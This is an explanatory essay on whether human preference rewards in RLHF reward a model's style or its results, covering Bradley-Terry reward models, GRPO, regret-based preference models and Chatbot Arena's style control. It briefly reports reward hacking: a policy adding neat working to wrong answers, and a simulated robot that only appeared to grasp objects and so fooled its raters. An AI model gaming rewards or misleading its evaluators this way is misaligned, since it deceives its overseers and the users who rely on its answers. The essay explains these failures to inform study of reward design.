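# Do human preference ratings reward how a language model answers or what it achieves?

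## What a preference reward is, and what counts as an outcome

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, each response gets a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a general term for a rule that picks actions, which here are pieces of text.

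In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers turn their choices into a reward. A reward can also come from a program, such as one that compares the last line of a response with a known answer. That program ignores everything above the last line, whereas a person sees the reasoning, tone and layout along with the answer, and any of these may affect the choice. Evidence can only partly settle whether rewards made from human comparisons must reward how a model answers or can reward what it achieves, because that also depends on what it means for a piece of text to achieve something.

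### From two responses to a score

RLHF starts from preference labels, each of which records that a rater judged one of two responses to the same prompt better than the other. The rater may be a paid annotator or a user who votes. Lambert's (2025) introductory textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course illustrates a label with a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other says it is because light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The rater picks the first, which is both more informative and better phrased, but the label does not record which quality decided the choice.

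The rating scale also affects the label. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes a five-point scale whose middle option is a tie, and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that has no middle option. On the eight-point scale, a rater given an equal-correctness pair (two responses that are both right, or both wrong to the same degree) must still favour one, so the choice has to rest on something other than correctness. In one of Lambert's teaching examples, the annotator prefers a reply that adds the Eiffel Tower and some history over the one-word reply "Paris."

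Raters cannot judge every response that training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score. The usual recipe rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r, and dividing top and bottom by the strength of A, gives

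P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)).

When the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and to about 88% if A scores two points higher.

To fit the scores, developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They run the model on both responses in a labelled pair and compute the loss −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it, and no particular score means "correct". A pair has a chosen response even when both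 responses are wrong.

A preference reward is a training reward that comes from preference labels, usually through a reward model. Lambert points out that it has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number. He also doubts that human preferences have the stable structure that a single score requires, since they change during labelling and with how the question is framed, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

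### From a score to a change in the policy

Several algorithms can turn scores into training. A widely used one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a mathematical language model. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, 64 of them in that work, and the reward model scores each. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

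According to *COPO* (2025), GRPO makes responses that score above the group average more likely and those that score below it less likely. PPO, an earlier algorithm, needs a separate network to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt, whereas GRPO uses the group average. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as a natural fit for reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

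The basic version of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) in a response, including the opening pleasantry, the working and the final number. Training on a reward that depends only on the final number will therefore still shift the style of responses toward whatever style happened to accompany correct numbers.

### Rewards that a program computes

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks, for example, whether an answer matches a known one or whether software passes a test. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 3* that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms but get the reward from different sources.

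The difference is clearest when every response in a group is correct. An answer check gives each of them 1, so every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A reward model will usually still score some of them higher than others, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. Suppose four correct responses score 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the last because of a neater layout. Their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and +1.73 for the fourth, exactly what an answer check would give three wrong responses and one right one. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator, which dampens the effect only when the gaps are tiny. With GRPO, then, once the policy gets most answers right, a reward model's slight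 preference for neat layout can affect training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong.

The division between programs and people doesn't match the division between results and style, though. A program can check whether a description of the ocean is all in lowercase, as one of Lambert's examples requires, and that is a verifiable reward for style. A learned score can also carry information about results, since *DeepSeekMath* trained its reward model on a rule's judgements of whether answers were correct.

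### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) advise designers to reward an agent for what they want it to achieve, not for how it achieves it. In their example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so it should earn reward only for winning. Designers should put knowledge of good methods elsewhere, for instance in the initial policy.

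The same chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty at each step for jerky motion. Two runs that place the same number of objects can earn different totals. The penalty concerns how the arm moves if the designers want only placed objects, but it is part of the outcome if they also want smooth handling, and the reward alone doesn't show which they want.

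The maxim can still be turned into a test. A reward is an outcome reward if any two responses to the same prompt that have the same result always receive the same score. If their scores can differ, it is a method-and-style reward. One pair with equal results and different scores shows that a reward fails the test, but no number of pairs with equal results and equal scores proves that it passes. Passing also doesn't show that a reward is good. A reward that gives every response zero passes, and so does one that gives points only for wrong answers.

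Researchers also use "outcome" to describe when a reward arrives. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call a reward outcome-level when it arrives once, at the end of a response, and step-level when it arrives after each step of reasoning. A reward model that gives a finished response a single score for charm is outcome-level in their sense, even though it can score two responses differently when both give the same answer.

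The same-result test cannot start until someone decides where the result lies, and for text there are at least three candidates.

The result may be the whole text. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, with a question such as who is president of the United States. A poem contains no separate answer to extract and check, and every word is part of what the user asked for. On this reading, two different texts are two different results, so the test excludes no reward that always gives the same text the same score.

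The outcome may instead be the final answer in the text, with everything else, including the reasoning, counted as method or style. Under this definition, an answer check depends only on the outcome by construction, while a preference reward does not if it gives different scores to any two responses with the same answer.

The result may also be what happens to the reader afterwards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call ratings "human prejudgement" when an expert gives them before an action has had its consequences. They favour rewards based on the consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. They also accept human reports of consequences, such as a person saying how much a headache hurts after following the model's advice on medication. They argue that a policy trained on prejudgement cannot learn a better strategy that raters fail to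 appreciate.

The textbook's definitions give this third reading some support. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary of an agent at the limit of its absolute control and count everything beyond as environment. A language model controls every word of its response but not what the reader does with it, so the text would be the action and the result would be what happens in the reader's life. But Sutton and Barto also let the boundary depend on the purpose. In an exercise on driving, they ask whether the actions are muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, forces at the tyres or choices of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one.

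### Three replies about a dose

An invented case shows how much hangs on the choice. A parent asks how many millilitres of a fictional syrup to give a child who weighs 20 kg. The dose is 10 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 40 mg per millilitre, so the child needs 200 mg, or 5 mL. The policy produces three replies:

- Reply A consists of "5 mL" and nothing else.
- Reply B is warm in tone, sets out the two steps of arithmetic and arrives at 5 mL.
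- Reply C is just as warm and orderly, but its working misreads the strength as 25 mg per millilitre and arrives at 8 mL.

An answer check gives A and B a 1 and C a 0. Suppose that a reward model fitted to the labels of hurried raters gives A 0.4, B 2.1 and C 1.9. These scores predict, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that such raters would prefer the wrong reply C to the bare correct reply A about 82% of the time, and B to C only about 55% of the time. If the three replies form one GRPO group, the advantages for A, B and C are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 with the answer check, and −1.41, +0.83 and +0.57 with the preference reward. Training on the preference reward would therefore discourage A most strongly, for being curt, whereas the answer check would most strongly discourage C, which gives the wrong dose.

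The third reading depends on what the parent does, so suppose that a parent who receives A distrusts the bare number and puts off the dose. A parent who receives B gives 5 mL. A parent who receives C reads the working, notices that the bottle states a different strength, redoes the sum and also gives 5 mL.

| Where the result lies | Replies with the same result | Answer check | Preference reward |
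|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | None | Outcome reward | Outcome reward |
| The final answer | A and B | Outcome reward | Method-and-style reward |
| What the parent then does | B and C | Method-and-style reward | Method-and-style reward |

The last row may look odd because answer checks are the usual example of an outcome reward. But if the goal is for the child to get the correct dose, the number in the text is only an intermediate step, like capturing a piece in chess. A reward based on the dose the child received would give B and C the same score. It would also be hard to obtain, and it would depend on the reader. If a less careful parent gave 8 mL after reading C, the three replies would lead to three different results, and neither reward would fail the test on them, even though the replies themselves haven't changed.

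A cue is a visible feature that a judge takes as evidence of something the judge has not checked. In the example, the tidy working in C is a cue for correctness. If answers that show their working tend to be right, this cue is reliable on average, but it can still mislead the judge in a particular case.

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. It is separate from correctness. For example, the model behind reply B might have recalled "5 mL" from a similar question in its training data and written the arithmetic afterwards. Every line of the working would then be true, even though the answer didn't come from it. The answer check and the reward model have access only to the text, so neither can detect this directly. The same limit applies to the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before their final answer.

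Gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. A policy that learned to attach neat working to every number, right or wrong, would be gaming the preference reward above. Lambert explains that in RLHF, developers penalise the policy for drifting from a frozen copy of its starting point, because it will otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. In RLVR they often weaken or drop the penalty, on the grounds that a correctness check leaves less to exploit. What counts as gaming depends on which result the user wanted. If a parent asked for a lesson in calculating doses, clear and correct working would be part of that result.

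### Three answers to test against the cases

On one view, preference rewards are always about method and style, because raters see only text. This is close to Silver and Sutton's complaint. It is strongest when the result comes later in the reader's life, and weaker when the result is in the final answer, since a rater can redo a sum. On a related view, people judge regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best decisions available at each step. Their labels would then be judgements of method even when the result is visible.

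The opposing view is that the text is the product, so rewarding the text rewards the result. This seems right for requests that have no right answer, such as those for a better poem, a clearer explanation or a kinder tone, and Lambert says these are the cases where developers use preferences. The view works poorly for the syrup example, because a parent has no use for a pleasant text that contains the wrong number. Many real requests mix the two kinds, and then only part of the text is the product.

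The remaining possibility is that what ratings reward depends on what the rater can check. If the hurried raters had a calculator and a minute to compare each reply with the question, most would presumably stop preferring C to A. The reward model fitted to their labels would then track the correct dose much better. It would still fail the same-result test at the final answer, because the raters would still prefer B to A, and on a scale without ties they would have to prefer one of them.

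## Clips of a moving agent: whether people judge results or decisions

Before developers trained chatbots on preference labels, researchers tried the method on short clips of simulated robots and video games. Researchers can use these clips to test whether people judge results or decisions, because they can assign a reward to every step and work out the best decisions. The view that raters judge regret comes from this research.

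### The clip in which better things happen

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the tasks' own rewards. Raters, mostly contractors, read a short description of a task and then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips. They could pick either clip, declare a tie or say they couldn't tell, and they took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers fitted a reward model to these labels while the agent trained on the model's scores, and they kept sending raters new clips as the agent's behaviour changed. On every robotics task, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched those trained on the real reward. In the games, with 5,500 labels, most agents learned a good deal but often fell short of that standard.

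The raters judged whole clips, but the reward model had to score single steps. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap by assuming that people tend to prefer the clip with more reward in it. The sum of the rewards in a clip is its partial return, and the Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

partial return(clip) = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + r(last step)

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(partial return(clip 1) − partial return(clip 2)).

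In line with this assumption, the instructions told raters to select the clip "in which better things happen", to judge only what they saw in it and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A rater who followed them would judge results, but only those that occurred within the two-second clip.

People seem to have looked further ahead anyway. In the racing game Enduro, an agent has to pass other cars, which it rarely manages while it is still trying moves at random. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, so they gave credit for driving that was leading to a pass before the pass happened. The agent that learned from their labels beat one that learned from the game's own score with a similar algorithm.

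People comparing clips could only reward what they could see. The standard versions of the robotics tasks subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people can't see torque in a video. Here, the programmed reward depended on a part of the robot's method that a reward learned from human preferences could not reflect.

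Limited visibility can also hide a failure. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight so that it only appeared to grip them. The raters presumably wanted a real grasp and didn't care whether it was graceful. But they could judge only from a flat image, so the reward built from their labels favoured whatever looked like a grasp. A system can therefore exploit a misleading cue even when raters have no preference about style. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth. People who judge a summary without access to the original document can be misled in much the same way.

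For some tasks, such as a backflip, the movement was the goal, so there was little difference between judging how the agent moved and judging what it achieved. The team used about 900 labels, which took less than an hour to collect, to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Writing a reward by hand took them two hours and, in their view, produced a much less elegant flip.

### Partial return and regret

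Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that partial return leaves out too much of what people care about. They describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash and is only scraped. The first clip contains more reward, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash in the first has not happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will still prefer the second.

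Their alternative takes into account where a clip starts and ends. The value of a situation is the total reward that an agent can expect from that point on. It depends on how the agent acts later, so they use the optimal value, written V*, which assumes the best possible decisions from then on. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

regret(clip) = V*(start) − [partial return(clip) + V*(end)]

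P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(regret(clip 2) − regret(clip 1)).

The bracket adds what the agent has collected to what it can still collect. Regret is therefore the amount the agent has lost through its decisions during the clip, and it is zero if every decision was the best available.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by much the same team, gives a small example. An agent on a grid loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal, and two clips show two moves each. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other a regret of 0. These regrets would result if, for example, both agents started five moves from the goal, where the best possible return, V*, is −5. The agent that walks away from the goal ends seven moves from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 −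 7) = 4. The agent that walks towards the goal ends three moves from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The partial return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that about 98% of choices will go to the agent that approaches the goal.

As with text, whether these clips have "the same result" depends on what counts as the result. They do if only the reward within the clip counts, but they differ if the agent's final position counts too. A rater who prefers less regret may therefore still be judging results, including some that would come after the clip ends.

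Results and decisions come apart when luck is involved, since a good decision can end badly. Knox and colleagues handle luck with the optimal advantage of an action. This is the total reward to expect from taking the action and then deciding as well as possible, minus V* of the situation in which the agent took it. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. (This is not the advantage in GRPO, which can be positive.) In general,

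regret(clip) = −[A*(step 1) + A*(step 2) + … + A*(last step)],

where A* is the optimal advantage. This equals the earlier formula when nothing depends on chance.

Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or take a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 points on average. A rater who strictly follows partial return ranks a won gamble above the safe choice and a lost gamble below it. A rater who strictly follows regret ranks the gamble above the safe choice whether it wins or loses. If the prize drops to 9, the safe choice becomes the better decision and the regret ranking flips, but the partial return ranking stays the same. In this case, judgements of individual outcomes don't show which decision is better.

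### What people chose in a delivery game

In 2022, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to compare the two accounts. In their game, a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move costs 1 dollar, or 2 on brick, while a coin adds 1 dollar and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers taught people these values, let them drive the van and then had each person compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. They dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

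The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could compute the partial return and regret of every clip and see which better predicted people's choices. On the loss introduced earlier, where lower is better, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for an uninformed guess. Very roughly, these losses correspond to giving a typical choice a probability of 54%, 57% and 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

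With large sets of labels, the rewards learned under both models produced near-optimal driving policies, but with small sets the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected an extra batch of labels solely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without those labels the partial return model did worse than random driving.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied how to train raters to follow one account or the other, but three of its control groups, which received no such training, provide further evidence. Always picking the clip with less regret matched 55.9%, 68.8% and 72.9% of these groups' labels, while always picking the clip with the higher partial return matched 48.6%, 53.7% and 60.0%. Two of the groups had only ten people each. All of this evidence comes from overlapping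 research teams and from small grid games whose rewards the players had learned beforehand.

A more serious limitation is that nothing in these games depended on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a third account, in which people judge the change in expected return, which is the reward in the clip plus V* at its end, minus V* at its start. Without chance, this is regret with the sign reversed, so the same labels support both accounts. The labels count against the idea that people only add up the reward inside a clip, but we can't tell from them whether people were judging the van's decisions or looking ahead to how the run would end.

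### An advantage function in the place of a reward

If people do judge by regret, a reward model fitted on the partial return assumption learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. Fitting gives each step a score so that the sums of the scores explain the labels. These scores are rewards when the labels follow partial return, but optimal advantages when they follow regret, because regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues asked what happens when developers use the optimal advantage as a reward without realising it.

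If the function is exact, rewarding an agent with it leaves the best policies the same as under the original reward, even though it scores every decision on the way to the goal and so resembles what Sutton and Barto warn against. The best action in any situation scores 0 and all others score less, so no agent can collect a total above 0, and only an agent that takes a best action at every step collects 0. A chess program with this reward would lose points for any move that worsened its prospects, but not for a sacrifice that led to a forced win. By contrast, a reward for capturing pieces would discourage the sacrifice.

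A shaped reward guides an agent along the way instead of only at the end. The optimal advantage is heavily shaped because each action's score already shows whether that action is the right one. In simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was only an estimate fitted to 100,000 artificial labels. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the partial return assumption works well in practice although it describes people poorly.

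An estimate brings a new problem because all its scores may be too high or too low by the same amount. As with other reward models, the labels don't determine this shift, and here it can change what the agent does. In the grid task, where each move loses 1 point, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and bumping into a wall, which wastes a move, has an advantage of −1. If all the learned scores are 1.5 too high, each bump scores 0.5, and an agent that maximises its total can keep bumping into the wall forever without reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, an agent may instead rush to end a task that it should continue. An agent that just takes the highest-scoring action at each step avoids both errors, because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which action scores highest.

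Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 simulated runs, with labels that a program generated from regret. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers' rule correctly predicted the better method based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going round in a loop and whether the best policy ends the task. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of a run partly corrected the scores. The distortion arises because comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, which affects a total over many steps, and not because of raters' tastes.

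### From clips to conversations

A chatbot's reply can count as a single action, to which the user responds. Raters usually compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers usually treat each reply as a complete task. Both replies then start from the same V*(prompt), and nothing follows them, so V*(end) is 0:

regret(reply 2) − regret(reply 1) = [V*(prompt) − r(reply 2)] − [V*(prompt) − r(reply 1)] = r(reply 1) − r(reply 2).

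The right-hand side is the difference in partial return, so the two models predict the same choices. This holds even if each token counts as a separate action, as long as raters compare finished replies, because adding a given token to a text has only one possible result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training on single-step decisions in effect removes the differences between the models. As Knox and colleagues point out, the code can also stay the same, and only the interpretation of the score changes.

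The evidence for regret is therefore of little help in understanding ordinary chatbot ratings. In all these models, r is a hidden reward that stands for whatever the rater values. The researchers set it in dollars for the delivery game, but someone rating the three replies about the syrup may value the right dose, the warm tone or both. Either model can represent any of these preferences, so neither implies that r depends only on the answer or that it includes style.

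With several turns, the accounts can differ sharply. In an invented support chat, each reply uses up 1 point of the user's patience, and solving the problem is worth 10 points. The chatbot can guess at a fix, which works 20% of the time, or ask for the error message, which guarantees that its next reply solves the problem. Asking is worth −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. Guessing is worth −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4, because the chatbot can still ask after a failed guess. Asking is the better decision, and guessing has a regret of 0.6. A rater compares one turn from each of two chats and can see whether the guess worked.

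| What the rater goes by | Chance of preferring the question to a guess that worked | Chance of preferring the question to a guess that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Below 0.01% | 50% |
| Change in expected return | 27% | 73% |
| Regret | 65% | 65% |

A rater who judges by partial return nearly always prefers a lucky guess to a question. When the guess fails, this rater is indifferent between the two, even though the chatbot that asked is one reply away from a solution. Training each turn separately on such labels would teach the chatbot to guess. A rater who judges by the change in expected return recognises the question's progress but also rewards luck. Only a rater who judges by regret evaluates the decision regardless of its outcome.

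Knox and colleagues observe that developers train chatbots for long conversations as if each reply were the whole task, and don't explain why. This would be harmless if raters judged by regret, because the score of a reply would already include its effect on later turns. But raters would then need to tell good decisions from bad ones, and Knox and colleagues expect people with less expertise to be less able to do so. A rater's estimate of V* is a forecast, and errors in it affect the label. For example, a rater who wrongly believes that a question wastes time will mark it down. Silver and Sutton see the same weakness in human prejudgement, and labels based on regret are more exposed to it than labels based on partial return.

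### Regret inside a single reply

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (June 2026) extended the idea to the reasoning steps within a reply. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. They support this with psychological research on how people simulate the future and think about missed alternatives. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), is unrelated to the 2025 paper *RePO* on GRPO.

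The method measures regret against a different forecast. Knox and colleagues assume the best possible decisions after the end of a clip. Kim and colleagues ask what to expect if the policy that wrote the text so far also writes the rest:

regret(step) = V*(text so far) − Q(text so far, step),

where Q is the expected total under that policy. For Knox and colleagues, a flawless but half-finished solution has no regret. For Kim and colleagues it can have some, because the writer may still slip.

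They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO scores a text by how much more likely it is under the policy in training than under a frozen reference policy. Kim and colleagues show that their regret can take the form

regret(step) = −α × [log(π*(step) / π_ref(step)) − D].

Here π* is the best policy, π_ref is the reference policy and α sets how strongly the method discourages drift from the reference. The logarithm is DPO's score, and the new term D measures how far the writer's later steps are likely to depart from those of the best policy. During training, the current policy stands in for π*.

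The researchers tested RePO on two small Qwen3 models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the replies, RePO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% with the smaller model, compared with 23.9% for DPO. With the larger model, RePO reached 55.1% and DPO 32.9%. KTO, a rival method based on people's aversion to losses, beat RePO with both models on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. In mathematics, RePO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons.

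These gains show that the formula is useful for training, but they are not evidence about how raters judge. The labels for the chat experiments were synthetic. For mathematics, Kim and colleagues paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and always labelled the correct one as preferred, so those labels depended only on results.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues took correct solutions, removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy under DPO from 72.6% to 77.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Under RePO, accuracy changed little, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that RePO already tends to penalise incomplete reasoning, as they think human judges typically do. The two versions of each solution are identical up to the cut, so a rater with this tendency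 would be responding to whether the solution had reached its result.

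## Chatbot Arena: what decides between two equally correct answers

Knox and colleagues set the true rewards in the delivery game themselves, so they could compare people's choices with those rewards. Everyday questions to a chatbot have no such known rewards, and usually the only evidence is the two replies and the choice between them. The website Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, has collected tens of millions of these choices, and its operators have used them to estimate how much a reply's length and layout affect which one people choose.

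### Votes between anonymous replies

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. In the basic procedure described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user asks a question, two unnamed language models reply, and the user votes for the better reply. Voters can also declare a tie or mark both replies as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. By June 2026, the site had more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

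Arena ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with one strength for each model instead of one score for each response. Developers can also train on the votes as preference labels. In July 2025, LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations with their votes, and the company shares further data with developers who test unreleased models on the site. In 2026, Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and began using it to rank new models before enough people had voted on them. For models released after the reward model's training data ended, its rankings correlated with those from live votes at more than 0.98. Later that year, Arena (2026) used 5 million votes to train image generators.

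A voter sees two finished texts and gets no reference answer to compare them with. Nothing prevents the voter from looking up a claim, but Arena describes checking facts by hand as slow and laborious, and says that votes may therefore not reflect accuracy. (Its arenas for code are different, because voters there can try out the program.)

### How correctness cancels

Let *correct* be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and let *style* be a number that rises with whatever raters like about the presentation. Suppose that a rater's score for a reply is

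r = a × correct + b × style,

where a and b are the weights of the two qualities. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so

P(reply 1 preferred) = logistic(a × (correct₁ − correct₂) + b × (style₁ − style₂)).

In an equal-correctness pair, the first bracket is zero. The weight a drops out, however large it is, and the formula becomes

P(reply 1 preferred) = logistic(b × (style₁ − style₂)).

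With the invented weights a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the formula gives these results:

| Reply 1 compared with reply 2 | Difference in score | Chance that reply 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equally correct, one unit more style | 0.6 | 65% |
| Correct against wrong, one unit less style | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 71% |
| Wrong against correct, three units more style | −1.5 + 1.8 = 0.3 | 57% |

A rater is equally likely to choose a wrong reply or a correct one when the wrong reply has a / b = 2.5 more units of style. A rater who cared much more about correctness, with a = 10, would almost never choose the wrong reply in the last row. But this rater would still choose the more stylish of two correct replies 65% of the time, because the two don't differ in correctness.

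The same cancellation affects what a reward model learns. For one labelled pair, the loss is −log logistic(a × difference in correctness + b × difference in style). Its slope with respect to a is proportional to the difference in correctness, so a pair of equally correct answers can change only b. A real reward model has no separate weights for correctness and style and has to infer correctness from the text, but it also can't learn anything about correctness from a pair of equally correct answers.

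As language models improve, two models' answers to the same question are more often equally correct. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 52% of questions. If each answers 90% correctly, that share rises to 82%. The real share is probably higher, since models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

Correctness also influences a vote only to the extent that the voter perceives it. If a voter can't tell that one reply is wrong, the two replies seem equally correct and the first term cancels as before. A model can therefore learn style from a pair even when a program could easily tell the right reply from the wrong one. Confident wording can make this worse by hiding an error.

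The argument has two limits. First, it requires b to differ from zero, but b would be zero for a voter who declared a tie whenever two replies were equally correct. Second, it counts everything besides correctness as style. Two correct explanations of photosynthesis may differ in how much they explain or whether they suit a ten-year-old, so the difference that remains after correctness cancels includes some substance along with everything else the rater values.

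### Eight correct replies

When two answers are equally correct, correctness cancels out of the comparison. This matters most during training, when a policy answers the same question many times. If all its replies are correct, an answer check gives them the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO, but a reward model still scores some higher than others.

Suppose that a reward model scores eight correct replies with the weights above. One reply has a style of 0, six have a style of 1 and one has a style of 2. Their rewards are 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The average is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −2 for the plainest reply, 0 for the six in the middle and +2 for the most stylish. In general, for a group of correct replies,

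advantage = [(a + b × style) − (a + b × average style)] / (b × standard deviation of style)

= (style − average style) / standard deviation of style.

Both weights have disappeared, so under GRPO even a tiny b has the full effect. An algorithm that didn't divide by the standard deviation would keep b in the result. A weak preference for style would then have a weaker effect, but it would still push the policy in the same direction.

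The result can be worse when a group contains a mistake. Suppose that seven replies are correct with a style of 0, and the eighth is wrong with a style of 3. The reward model gives 1.5 to each correct reply and 1.8 to the wrong one, which produces advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. An answer check would reverse the signs. Although the reward model's scores differ by only 0.3, training would strongly encourage the wrong reply.

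### Style control

Arena's voters respond to more than correctness, according to the site's own analysis. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published *Does style matter?*, which introduced a method called style control. The method estimates how models would rank if their replies did not differ in length or layout.

They added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of the reply in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature has its own coefficient, fitted together with the models' strengths:

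P(A preferred to B) = logistic(strength(A) − strength(B) + g₁ × length difference + g₂ × heading difference + g₃ × list difference + g₄ × bold difference).

For each feature, the difference is

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B),

which the researchers then rescaled so that the coefficients were comparable. Dividing by the sum measures the gap in proportion to the replies. Before rescaling, the length difference is 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20 tokens.

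The fitted coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One rescaled unit of extra length gives a reply a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, while one extra unit of lists, headings or bold text gives it less than 51%. The effect of length is much smaller than the invented b of 0.6, but it matters in a close ranking. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, 0.249 equals about 43 points, and Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as statistically indistinguishable.

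Several models moved many places once LMSYS controlled for these features:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Layout controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

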